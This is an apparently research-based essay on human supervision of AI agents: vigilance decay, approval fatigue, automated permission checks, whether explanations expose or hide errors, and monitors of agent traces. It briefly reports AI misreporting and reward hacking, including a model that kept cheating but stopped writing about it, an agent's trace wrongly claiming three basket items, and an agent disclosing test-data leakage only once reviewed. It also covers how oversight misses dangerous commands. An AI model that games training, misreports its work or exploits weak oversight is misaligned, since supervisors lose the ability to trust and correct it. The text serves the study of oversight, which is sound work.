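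Passi and Singh share Green's distrust of nominal oversight but maintain that agents will always need some human supervision, because even good ones fail. Green's remedy allows for such supervision. Before a public agency adopts an algorithm, he wants it to justify using one at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review. Before signing the contract, the welfare office would give caseworkers a normal day's files, including some from honest claimants whom the software had wrongly flagged, and count how many of those claimants they cleared.

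## The case against depending on human vigilance

A caseworker who passes such a test may still miss wrong decisions a year later. Suppose the software had wrongly flagged an honest claimant in one test file in ten, and the vendor then improves it until this happens in one file in 500. The caseworker has the same authority and training and cares as much about honest claimants, but she can now read for days without finding anything to correct. Much of the research on automation suggests that she will check the files badly however willing she is, because people can't keep watching closely for errors that almost never occur. If so, employers should change the work and depend less on her attention.

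### What automation leaves for people to do

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the problem with examples from process plants and flight decks. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of other tasks. The operator mostly has to watch the machine and take over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both.

Drawing on vigilance research going back to 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators log the readings doesn't solve this, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can replace the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Checking a computer's decisions is harder still. A plant installs a computer because it decides faster than a person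 and takes more into account, so the operator can't follow each decision and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. The clerk looking at a table in which every account balances is in the same position.

Taking over from a machine requires skill, which fades without practice. When an experienced operator changes a setting, she makes few adjustments and the process moves smoothly to its new level, while a beginner keeps overshooting. After a long period of watching a machine do this, the expert may perform like a beginner. She also has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than normal. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process, but an operator responding to an alarm has no time for that.

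Office skills can fade in the same way. If the agent does the reconciliations for two years and then can't account for £40,000 spread over three suppliers, the clerk has to find the money. She learned how each supplier bills by matching hundreds of easy invoices, but the agent now does that matching. A successor who joined last year never learned it. Bainbridge had the same worry about the automated plants of her day, which relied on former manual operators whose skills later generations would lack.

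She suggested automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. She also suggested that operators take hands-on control for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impractical. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a developing fault can hide the problem until it is beyond control. The agent that booked an unexplained £40 as a bank charge hid a fault in much the same way. Her final irony was that systems that rarely need human help may require the most investment in training.

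Bainbridge reported few measurements, and some of her argument applies poorly to offices. A failing reactor may give its operator only seconds to act, whereas the clerk can usually leave a doubtful payment until the morning. The clerk can therefore lose some speed without much harm, but she still needs to know the suppliers.

### How often people miss rare faults

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The routine's detection rate stayed low or stayed high for some people, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

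After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people with the changing one. But when monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whatever the routine's reliability. So they could monitor it well, at least for half an hour, but did it badly when they had other work. A clerk who did nothing but check the agent for half an hour might also do it well, but companies buy agents so that clerks can do other work.

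*Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports an experiment in which people looked for tools among other objects on a noisy background. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did.

Later work found the same pattern with much rarer targets and with experts. For *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, Mitroff describes players looking for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists read the same cancers both in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and in a set where it was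 common.

| What people looked for | Found when common | Found when rare |
|---|---|---|
| Tools among other objects | 93% | 70% |
| Illegal items in a game | 92% | 27% |
| Cancers in mammograms | 88% | 70% |

"Common" means something different in each row. In the game, it means only that the item appeared more than 1 per cent of the time.

Cox (2026) summarises the usual explanation in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*. When targets are rare, people demand stronger evidence before reporting one, and they stop searching sooner. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) objected in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* that many of the misses were hasty responses. When people could correct their last answer, they caught many of their mistakes. If approving an agent's action works the same way, giving the clerk a short time to take back her approval might help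 more than warning her to concentrate. Haste is probably a weaker explanation for the mammographers, who were doing their normal work.

None of these people were reading ledgers or computer commands, so the rates may not carry over. A knife in a suitcase has a familiar shape, whereas a misclassified supplier looks like any other. But people checking an agent's work probably also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which weakens the economic case for checking. The bookkeeper's check on the more reliable agent was worth $1.25 if she still caught half of the errors, but only 75 cents if their rarity meant she caught 30 per cent.

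Fewer faults still slip through when the agent is more reliable. At Wolfe and colleagues' rates, people searching 1,000 pictures would miss 35 tools if there were 500 to find, and three if there were ten. But the person contributes less as faults become rarer, so a company that counts on her to catch half of the remaining faults will be disappointed.

### What happens with approval prompts

Approval prompts are a vigilance task of this kind, because most of them concern safe actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts in its coding agent but reject 39 per cent of the plans presented for their approval. The 97 per cent figure doesn't show that they approve carelessly, because if two prompts in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8 per cent.

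Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which the right answer was known. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command could not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic also counted the cases where the testers and the check disagreed, and the remaining figures in the table can be calculated by subtraction.

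| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A company that used both the check and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than with the check alone. The testers were a poor backup because they did worst where the check failed. They refused 15 per cent of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5 per cent of those it allowed.

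Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. That fits the research on vigilance, but fatigue within the session can't explain most of the failures, because testers approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early on. Perhaps they were already used to clicking through prompts, or little was at stake.

Anthropic commissioned the study and sells the automated check that did better. The testers weren't working in their own codebases, so a destructive command wouldn't have harmed their own work. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Each saw only one planted command, so the study can't show whether a first mistake would have made them more careful. For the same reason, the early and late refusals came from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker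 to click from the start. The headline comparison also leaves out safe commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent.

Anthropic also used a model to grade harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. Users had mostly chosen their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who chose which.

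The programmer Simon Willison, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), agrees that people can't keep approving actions safely all day, but points out that the automated check still missed 11 per cent of the commands. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that the check protects against malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads.

In the nearest outside comparison, people did much better. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives the full results of the simulated day that Salerno and colleagues describe. The participants had no professional software background, and seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the user's request. Yan's figures imply that people who decided on every action blocked about 60 per cent of those seven. That was about six points more than an automated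 reviewer blocked, a difference that could easily be chance. A third group, which set standing rules in advance, blocked only about 40 per cent. Most of its rules required the agent to ask first, and most of the excessive actions that got through were ones people had approved when asked.

More than a third of the actions in Yan's experiment were faulty, so people had good reason to stay alert, while Anthropic's testers had to spot one dangerous command in a whole session. Research on rare targets predicts that people will miss more faults when faults are rare. But the faults in Yan's experiment may also have been easier to see because participants read descriptions of everyday actions, such as spending money or deleting something, rather than computer commands.

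Unclear prompts are an alternative explanation for high approval rates. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents' handling of files and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave them too little information. For example, approving a request to run "python3 setup.py" allows any code hidden in that file to run, but the request looks routine, so even a perfectly alert supervisor who saw only the request would approve it.

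People who carefully check one part of an agent's work don't always check the rest as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices gave such approvals more often than those who didn't. They may have used agents more heavily, but knowing about the danger evidently didn't keep them vigilant.

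Automated checks have since become the default in many sessions.

### Replace the watcher or rebuild the skill

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, also start from approval fatigue, but they want to restore people's ability to supervise, which they think the design of agents is wearing down. A user has to pursue her own goal while judging a fast stream of plans, actions and summaries, so she starts relying on shortcuts, such as assuming the agent will follow its plan. She then does less of the work that keeps her judgement sharp, such as looking for evidence and considering alternatives, and becomes less able to find faults. Someone new to the task may never develop that judgement.

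Mitchell and colleagues describe a further risk, though they have not shown that it occurs. Training models on users' approval could create a feedback loop. A tired supervisor approves a confident summary that is easy to skim, training rewards the model for writing it, and later summaries give her even less reason to look closely.

The evidence for skill loss is suggestive. Mitchell and colleagues cite a review of students who relied too much on AI dialogue systems, early brain recordings from people who wrote essays with AI, and a blog post and a forum post about supervising agents. None of these measures how quickly a working supervisor loses the ability to find faults. To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has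 to authorise as its plan unfolds.

Their remedies include asking supervisors to record their own view before seeing the agent's, and to do the underlying task regularly without AI. The first is a forcing design, and such designs have a mixed record. The second is close to Bainbridge's period of hands-on control. They also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, and barring people from giving approvals that benefit them.

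The two camps overlap. Mitchell and colleagues want automated checks for anything that doesn't need human judgement, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. They differ more over what happens to the reviewer once the routine approvals are gone. Anthropic measured how many harmful actions got through, while Mitchell and colleagues are more concerned with whether, two years later, anyone can still judge the changes that the automated check leaves to people. Someone who reviews only one high-stakes change a month is in the position of the operator Bainbridge described, who gets too little practice to stay skilled.

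They also disagree about how far people can regain their vigilance. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. It adds that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias. This counts against teaching supervisors to notice when their attention is slipping, which Mitchell and colleagues also recommend. It counts less against rotation or protected time for checking, because Parasuraman and colleagues found that people monitored well when monitoring was their only task.

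How much human checking a team can give up may depend on which faults would do the most harm. An automated check can recognise a command that would delete a production database. It is less likely to flag an agent wrongly posting £40 to bank charges, because the agent is allowed to post there and only someone who knows that the supplier is local would notice the mistake. A software team that mainly fears destructive commands can therefore give up more human checking than an accounts office that mainly fears plausible mistakes.

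Limiting what an agent can access would reduce the need for both automated checks and human vigilance. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. In Wu and colleagues' survey, more than half of the answers about what would justify more autonomy called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. But the clerk's agent can't reconcile the accounts without seeing them, so limits alone can't prevent every fault.

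Mitchell and colleagues come closest to conflict with Bainbridge when they suggest planting known errors in an agent's work and giving supervisors who miss them a break, a different task or retraining. This is the most direct attempt to restore vigilance, and it also makes errors less rare. If 1,000 payments contain five real errors and a clerk finds 30 per cent of them, she catches one or two. If planting 50 more raised her detection rate to 60 per cent, she would catch three real errors but also have to deal with dozens of planted ones.

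Bainbridge advised against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because the operator would stop trusting it. She cited an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work. Planted errors need not make the agent less reliable, since the company can remove them before any money leaves the bank. But the clerk can't tell which errors are planted until someone tells her, and in the meantime she may start redoing payments that were right. A company that tries this should therefore count the correct payments she rejects as well as the errors she finds.

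## Do explanations expose errors or make them convincing?

Planted errors can also test whether showing the agent's work helps supervisors catch mistakes. Supervisors who get explanations should reject more wrong outputs if the explanations expose faults, but will accept more of everything, right or wrong, if the explanations mainly persuade. The agent's reason for booking £40 as a bank charge exposes a fault only because the clerk knows that the supplier is local.

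A rise in overall accuracy doesn't settle the matter, since accepting more of a reliable AI's advice reduces mistakes even when people can't tell good advice from bad. The size of the gain also depends on how accurate they are alone. In the model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), following advice changes the result only when the person and the AI would have given different answers, so

- change in accuracy = (share of cases only the AI gets right × change in following correct advice) − (share only the person gets right × change in following incorrect advice)

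When an AI is more accurate than the people it advises, an explanation can raise their accuracy without helping them tell right advice from wrong. Suppose an explanation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to follow advice, whether it is right or wrong. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, the person is right 60 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, only the AI is right in 36 per cent of cases and only the person in 6 per cent. Accuracy then rises by 3 points, which is 10 per cent of the gap between those shares. If both are right 80 per cent of the time, the two shares are equal and accuracy stays the same. A fair test therefore needs an AI about as accurate as the people it advises, or separate results for right and wrong advice.

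### Acceptance of right and wrong answers

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked 1,626 participants to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test, with an AI's help. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the logic questions, which was close to people's accuracy without it. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation. For reviews, this highlighted the text that best supported the AI's answer, and for logic questions it was a short written argument.

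On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 per cent when the AI also explained its answer. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy in any of the three tasks. For the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

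Explanations had the opposite effect on book reviews. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its explanation did about 5 per cent better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes were easy for people to recognise, so they may have learned to rely on it less. After every answer, participants found out whether they were right, which made this learning easier than it would be for a clerk who hears about a wrong payment weeks later.

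They also tried a display that gave reasons for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in these cases, but they were no more accurate, perhaps because someone who doubts the AI still has to solve the problem. When participants described how they had used the AI, 42 per cent mentioned the explanations, but only 5 per cent said they had used them to check its reasoning.

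Later research suggests that the small overall effect was typical. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled experiments with 7,706 participants that compared AI advice with and without explanations. Explanations improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.16. At that size, the average person who gets explanations does better than about 54 per cent of people who don't. The average effect was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, which was not statistically significant, and 0.28 in those with a high risk. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

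Haag measured accuracy without separating right advice from wrong. The average effect could therefore be small because people ignored the explanations, or because gains when the advice was right cancelled out losses when it was wrong. Two recent experiments separated the two kinds of advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. People overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The odds of a correct decision rose by 16 per cent overall, but the paper warns against concluding that people had become better at telling good advice from bad.

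*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model made people rely on the AI more, and much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. Accuracy did not meaningfully change. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result needs to be replicated, but it is what we would expect if explanations persuade people.

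Some of the results may be weak simply because participants didn't read the explanations closely enough to notice errors. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that its researchers had wrongly assumed participants would read every explanation in detail.

There is better evidence that explanations help people decide what to delegate. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, some domain experts first learned how an AI generally reached its predictions. They became better at judging their own ability, and handed tasks to the AI more often and more effectively. Explanations could likewise help a clerk decide which invoices to give the agent, but she could still miss a fault in the table it returns.

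### Three studies of a web-browsing agent

An agent's trace is a much longer kind of explanation. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested traces in three studies at Microsoft Research, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses websites while listing its steps and saving screenshots.

In the opening study, people gave the agent three tasks and could edit its plan, take over the browser or try again. The result was wrong in one of nine completed attempts to order a pizza and in five of ten attempts to list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site. When people asked what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, ten of the 12 attempts were wrong. The most common cause, in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the right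 answer. These figures are for the person and the agent together, so they don't show how many errors a better trace would have exposed.

The next study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation display gave a written summary with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, for example that the family would bring no guests to the aquarium. With all three, people could also open the full trace.

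| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Right answers judged correctly | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per answer | 6.5 min | 6.5 min | 8.7 min |

The percentages for wrong answers are based on about 23 judgements per display. Each display also had different tasks, so the flowchart may have done worst because the faults in its tasks were harder to find.

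People's written reasons for their decisions are more informative than the ranking. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. One explained that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". But an agent can make mistakes while following a sensible plan. To work out the saving on aquarium passes, it made sense to look up the prices, multiply and subtract. The agent guessed one of the prices, and approving the plan did not test that guess.

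An explanation exposes errors only to the extent that it looks different when the answer is wrong. Suppose an agent is right 70 per cent of the time, and its plan looks sensible in 95 per cent of the cases where it is right and 85 per cent of those where it is wrong. Seeing a sensible plan should raise a supervisor's estimate that the answer is right from 70 to only 72 per cent. Suppose she instead checks for a screenshot of every price the agent used, and finds a full set for 95 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones. A full set should raise her estimate from 70 to 92 per cent.

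In the last study, the researchers added the specification to the full trace and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the standard trace. Half the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and averages Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

| | Standard trace | New display |
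|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught, of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Right answers rejected, of 24 | 2 | 0 |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People found errors faster with the new display (g = −0.65), but their accuracy barely changed (g = 0.18). The small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer right answers. They accepted 46 per cent of the wrong answers with either display.

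The last two rows show how confident people were in their own verdicts. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right with the new display than with the standard trace (g = 0.85). With the standard trace, they were less confident after accepting a wrong answer than after accepting a right one, so low confidence gave some warning of a missed error. That difference disappeared with the new display, so a manager who rechecked only the approvals that staff felt unsure about would have lost a useful signal.

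Twelve people are too few to show whether the display helped. The 95 per cent confidence interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the effect could be anything from moderate harm to a large benefit. The interval for the time taken to catch an error also includes zero, and the one for confidence only just excludes it (0.01 to 1.88). An experiment with two separate groups would need about 480 people in each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.18. Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden differences between the displays.

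Small studies are better at showing how people come to accept a wrong answer. In interviews, several people said they had accepted one because the process seemed reasonable. Participants in the final study reasoned the same way, though less often. This is good evidence that traces can mislead people in this way, but it doesn't show how often they do.

### Explanations that make a check possible

Explanations may still be useful despite these results. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps people decide only as far as it lets them verify the AI's answer. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that says so, the reader can check the answer at a glance. If it calls a film review positive and highlights a sentence praising the special effects, that sentence isn't enough to check the answer, because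 the review may end by calling the film terrible.

Fok and Weld support this with 29 results from earlier research. A person and an AI together did better than either alone in all five cases where the explanation made a check possible, including the maze task of Vasconcelos and colleagues. They did not do better in 21 cases where the explanation allowed no check. In the other three, the pair also did better, but showing the AI's answer and confidence without any explanation had the same effect. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations made a check possible.

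The later web-browsing studies are a harder test of the idea that showing evidence exposes errors better than showing the process. Two results fit this idea. The flowchart, which mostly showed the process, did worst at exposing errors, and the specification, which tied each requirement to evidence, did best. But the final display also linked every requirement to evidence, and people caught no more errors than before.

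Part of the reason may be that the display repeated the agent's claims. If the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display put a green tick next to that requirement. The links also led only to what the agent had looked at. Someone can use them to check that each of five recipes contains tuna, but not that the site has no sixth tuna recipe. One participant said they could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete.

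Fok and Weld anticipated this problem with a variation on the maze, in which the question is which of three exits has the shortest route from the start. Showing a valid route to one exit proves very little, because another exit may be closer. They predict that the explanation would help if it showed the shortest route to each exit. Similarly, links from each matched payment to its invoice can show the clerk that the matches are right, but she needs an independent total, the bank's closing balance, to see that the agent has left nothing out.

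A person who can tell that an answer is wrong also still has to find the right one. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI is right only 10 per cent of the time, but people can always tell when it is right. Using it raises the accuracy of someone who is 80 per cent accurate alone to 82 per cent, and that of someone who is 50 per cent accurate to 55. Similarly, the people who noticed the agent's guess about the aquarium price still had to find the real price and decide which day's ticket to compare it with.

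Full verification may be too strict a requirement. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) instead measures how much an explanation adds to what people already know. In its reanalysis of two earlier experiments, explanations reliably improved people's decisions about which hotel reviews were fake, but added little when people judged whether a text was positive, presumably because they could already tell. By this measure, an explanation can help without proving anything, as when the clerk learns how the agent has classed her supplier. The paper suggests testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply the information they lack.

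### Whether the account is true

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output. Fok and Weld argue that when someone has to judge a single answer, faithfulness matters less than whether the explanation lets them verify the answer. For example, a mathematician may guess a result and work out the proof afterwards. The proof doesn't describe how she found the result, but a colleague can use it to check the result. Conversely, a list of every numerical weight in a large model would be a faithful explanation that nobody could use.

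With an agent, the supervisor relies on the trace to learn what happened as well as why. The participant whose pizza order went wrong had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. According to the trace, the agent had added three items to the basket. The participant believed this, but the basket held only two. Designers can prevent this kind of false report by having software record clicks and file changes instead of relying on the model's account, but they have no comparable record of the model's reasons.

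Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn, citing research from 2023 and 2024, that a generative model's explanation may not match the process that produced its output. In a 2025 experiment by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, a model under heavy training kept cheating but stopped writing about it. This shows that training can create such a gap, but not how often an ordinary office agent gives a false reason.

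An explanation can also be wrong about the subject itself. In an experiment reported in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people classifying birds with an AI's help were less accurate when its explanations were deliberately incorrect, particularly if they weren't experts. In another experiment, on architectural styles, people who had worked with incorrect explanations did worse when they later worked alone. A clerk who keeps reading an agent's confident but wrong explanations that differences are bank charges could start making the same mistake herself.

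She can judge today's £40 from the invoice and the supplier's address, however the agent reached its answer. But to predict next month's mistakes, she needs a faithful account of how it decides. If the agent says it classes suppliers by address but actually goes by whether their names sound foreign, she will watch the wrong suppliers.

### Reporting choices with evidence

One way around this problem is to search the record of the agent's work for choices the supervisor should know about, without relying on the agent's own account. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that drops incomplete records from an analysis. The choice may be sensible, but the user should see it because it changes which population the results describe.

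Their method groups the record into small units, each containing what the user asked, what the agent did and what came back, and links each unit to its source. Fixed rules do the grouping without a language model. An AI model then reads the grouped record and lists the choices a person should check.

Sun and colleagues tested eight models as monitors of software work, using either the ordinary record or an organised one. One test used 100 real coding sessions in which the user had later objected to something the agent did. The models were given only the record from before the objection. Depending on the model, they found at least one correct piece of evidence in 34 to 55 per cent of sessions with the ordinary record, and in 37 to 61 per cent with the organised one. In another test, the researchers changed the behaviour of programs in ways that the existing tests did not detect. With the organised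 record, all eight models became better at locating the changed code, but they could not always describe the change after finding it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score for location rose from 0.46 to 0.67 out of 1, while its score for describing what had changed stayed at 0.60.

Evidence was harder to find in longer sessions. With the ordinary record, three of the models found it in an average of 67 per cent of the shortest sessions and 42 per cent of the longest. The organised record added about 11 percentage points in the longest sessions, where a supervisor most needs help.

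The researchers also added the method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for five research tasks. In one, data set aside for testing had leaked into the training data and produced an apparent improvement. Codex disclosed the problem only when the review was added, and it then kept the earlier version. The results were similar in the other four cases, though the researchers selected all five.

These experiments measure how well AI models find an agent's choices, not how well people judge those choices. If even the best monitor finds no relevant evidence in four out of ten sessions, a supervisor who assumes its list is complete could be falsely reassured, as were the people who trusted the green ticks.

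### An experiment that could settle the question

A good experiment would give different groups different explanations for the same set of answers, including some answers with deliberate errors. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, is a useful model. It varied the type of explanation, whether the AI was right, and the AI's stated certainty. Participants chose between using the AI's answer and doing more research, then said which information they had relied on.

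For agents, supervisors could each judge 20 finished tasks, four of them with a seeded error. Everyone would see the agent's answer. One group would see nothing else, and the others would also see one of these:

- a fluent description of how such tasks are usually done, with no details of this one
- the agent's full account of its steps and reasons
- a list of its choices, with links to original sources and an independent way to check for omissions

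Some errors should be visible in the agent's account, some should be visible only in the original sources, and some should be omissions. The researchers would record both error rates, confidence, time spent and whether people opened the explanation. With about 150 people per group, the study would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in overreliance from 46 to 36 per cent, if each person's judgements are only weakly correlated with one another.

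If explanations mainly persuade, people who read the general description will accept more answers, both right and wrong, even though it contains nothing about the task. If seeing the work is enough, people who read the full account will reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. If Fok and Weld are right, the list with sources will expose the most errors, including omissions, while the full account will help only with errors that people can check from the account itself.

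## Does experience make people better supervisors?

Most people in those experiments had never used the AI system before. The clerk may have worked with her agent for a year, and by now she approves most of its postings without opening the trace. She may have learned from practice when to step in, so she skips the domestic invoices and looks closely at anything that involves a refund. Or she may have stopped looking because the tables balanced all year. She checks less in both cases, so counting her checks can't show which is true. A better measure is the share of the agent's faults that she catches, which should be at least as high as in her first month if she has learned from practice, and lower if success has made her complacent.

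### More automatic approval and more interruptions

The largest set of records comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which studied how people use the company's coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, the agent asked permission for each action unless the user changed the settings. New users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among people who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around ten sessions did so in 5 per cent of turns (a turn is the work the agent does between a user's prompt and its next stop), and more experienced users in about 9 per cent.

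Anthropic interprets this as a change of method. Newcomers approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, pointing out that even experienced users let more than 90 per cent of steps pass without intervening. Like a high approval rate, though, that may be appropriate if the agent seldom makes mistakes.

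Usage logs can't establish whether experience makes people better supervisors because they don't record how many faults there were to catch. Suppose a newcomer's agent goes wrong in ten turns out of 100 and she interrupts five of them. If she later interrupts nine of the ten, she has become a much better supervisor. But if she has moved on to harder work, where the agent goes wrong in 30 turns out of 100, nine interruptions mean she catches 30 per cent of the faults instead of 50. Anthropic acknowledges that harder tasks may explain some of the rise in interruptions.

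People also often interrupt for reasons other than catching a fault. In Anthropic's sample, 32 per cent of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or a correction, 17 per cent were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent were because the person already had enough help to carry on alone.

The most experienced users may have been unusual from the start. Anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day, because the figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026. Such heavy users may already have preferred automatic approval in their first week. People who abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, as in the experiments on algorithm aversion, would never reach 750 sessions. Anthropic also published the two trends separately, so they don't show whether the people who approve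 automatically are the ones who interrupt.

Later logs will be even harder to interpret because Anthropic has made automated checks the default on several plans. If manual approval falls further, the reason may simply be that people kept the default.

Wu and colleagues' survey found no sign that developers who give their agents more freedom use more safeguards, as we would expect if experienced users replaced approval with other controls. The researchers compared the autonomy developers gave agents in 11 kinds of work with how often they approved seven kinds of action without a close look. More autonomy went with more of these approvals in 48 of the 77 comparisons, but it did not go with greater use of a safeguard in any of 110 comparisons. Developers who knew of security incidents also approved more actions without a close look. Heavier use of agents doesn't seem to explain this, because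 the association remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. However, the survey relies on what developers said about their own habits.

Interviews give some support to both readings. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes how 17 developers supervised the agents they regularly used. The developers set limits before the agent started and planned the work with it, neither of which would show up in a count of interruptions. They also settled for efficient rather than perfect oversight, for example by treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company as the interviewers, and the study had no comparison group of beginners.

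### When the agent stops to ask

Agents can also interrupt their own work to consult the supervisor. Kostov's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reposts the company's findings that, on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks.

Claude Code stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops). It stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request 13 per cent of the time, and to get approval for an action 11 per cent. Anthropic takes the higher rate of stops on complex tasks as a sign that the agent can partly tell when it is uncertain, but concedes that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

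Independent records are less favourable. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. About 69 per cent of the data came from Claude Code. Agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification, but people rarely interrupted them either (4.5 per cent of turns), so this doesn't contradict Anthropic's comparison. In 45.7 per cent of turns, however, people objected after the agent had stopped, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. If that is typical, a study that counts only interruptions would miss about ten objections for each one it records. A language model classified the objections, and people who publish their logs may not be typical users.

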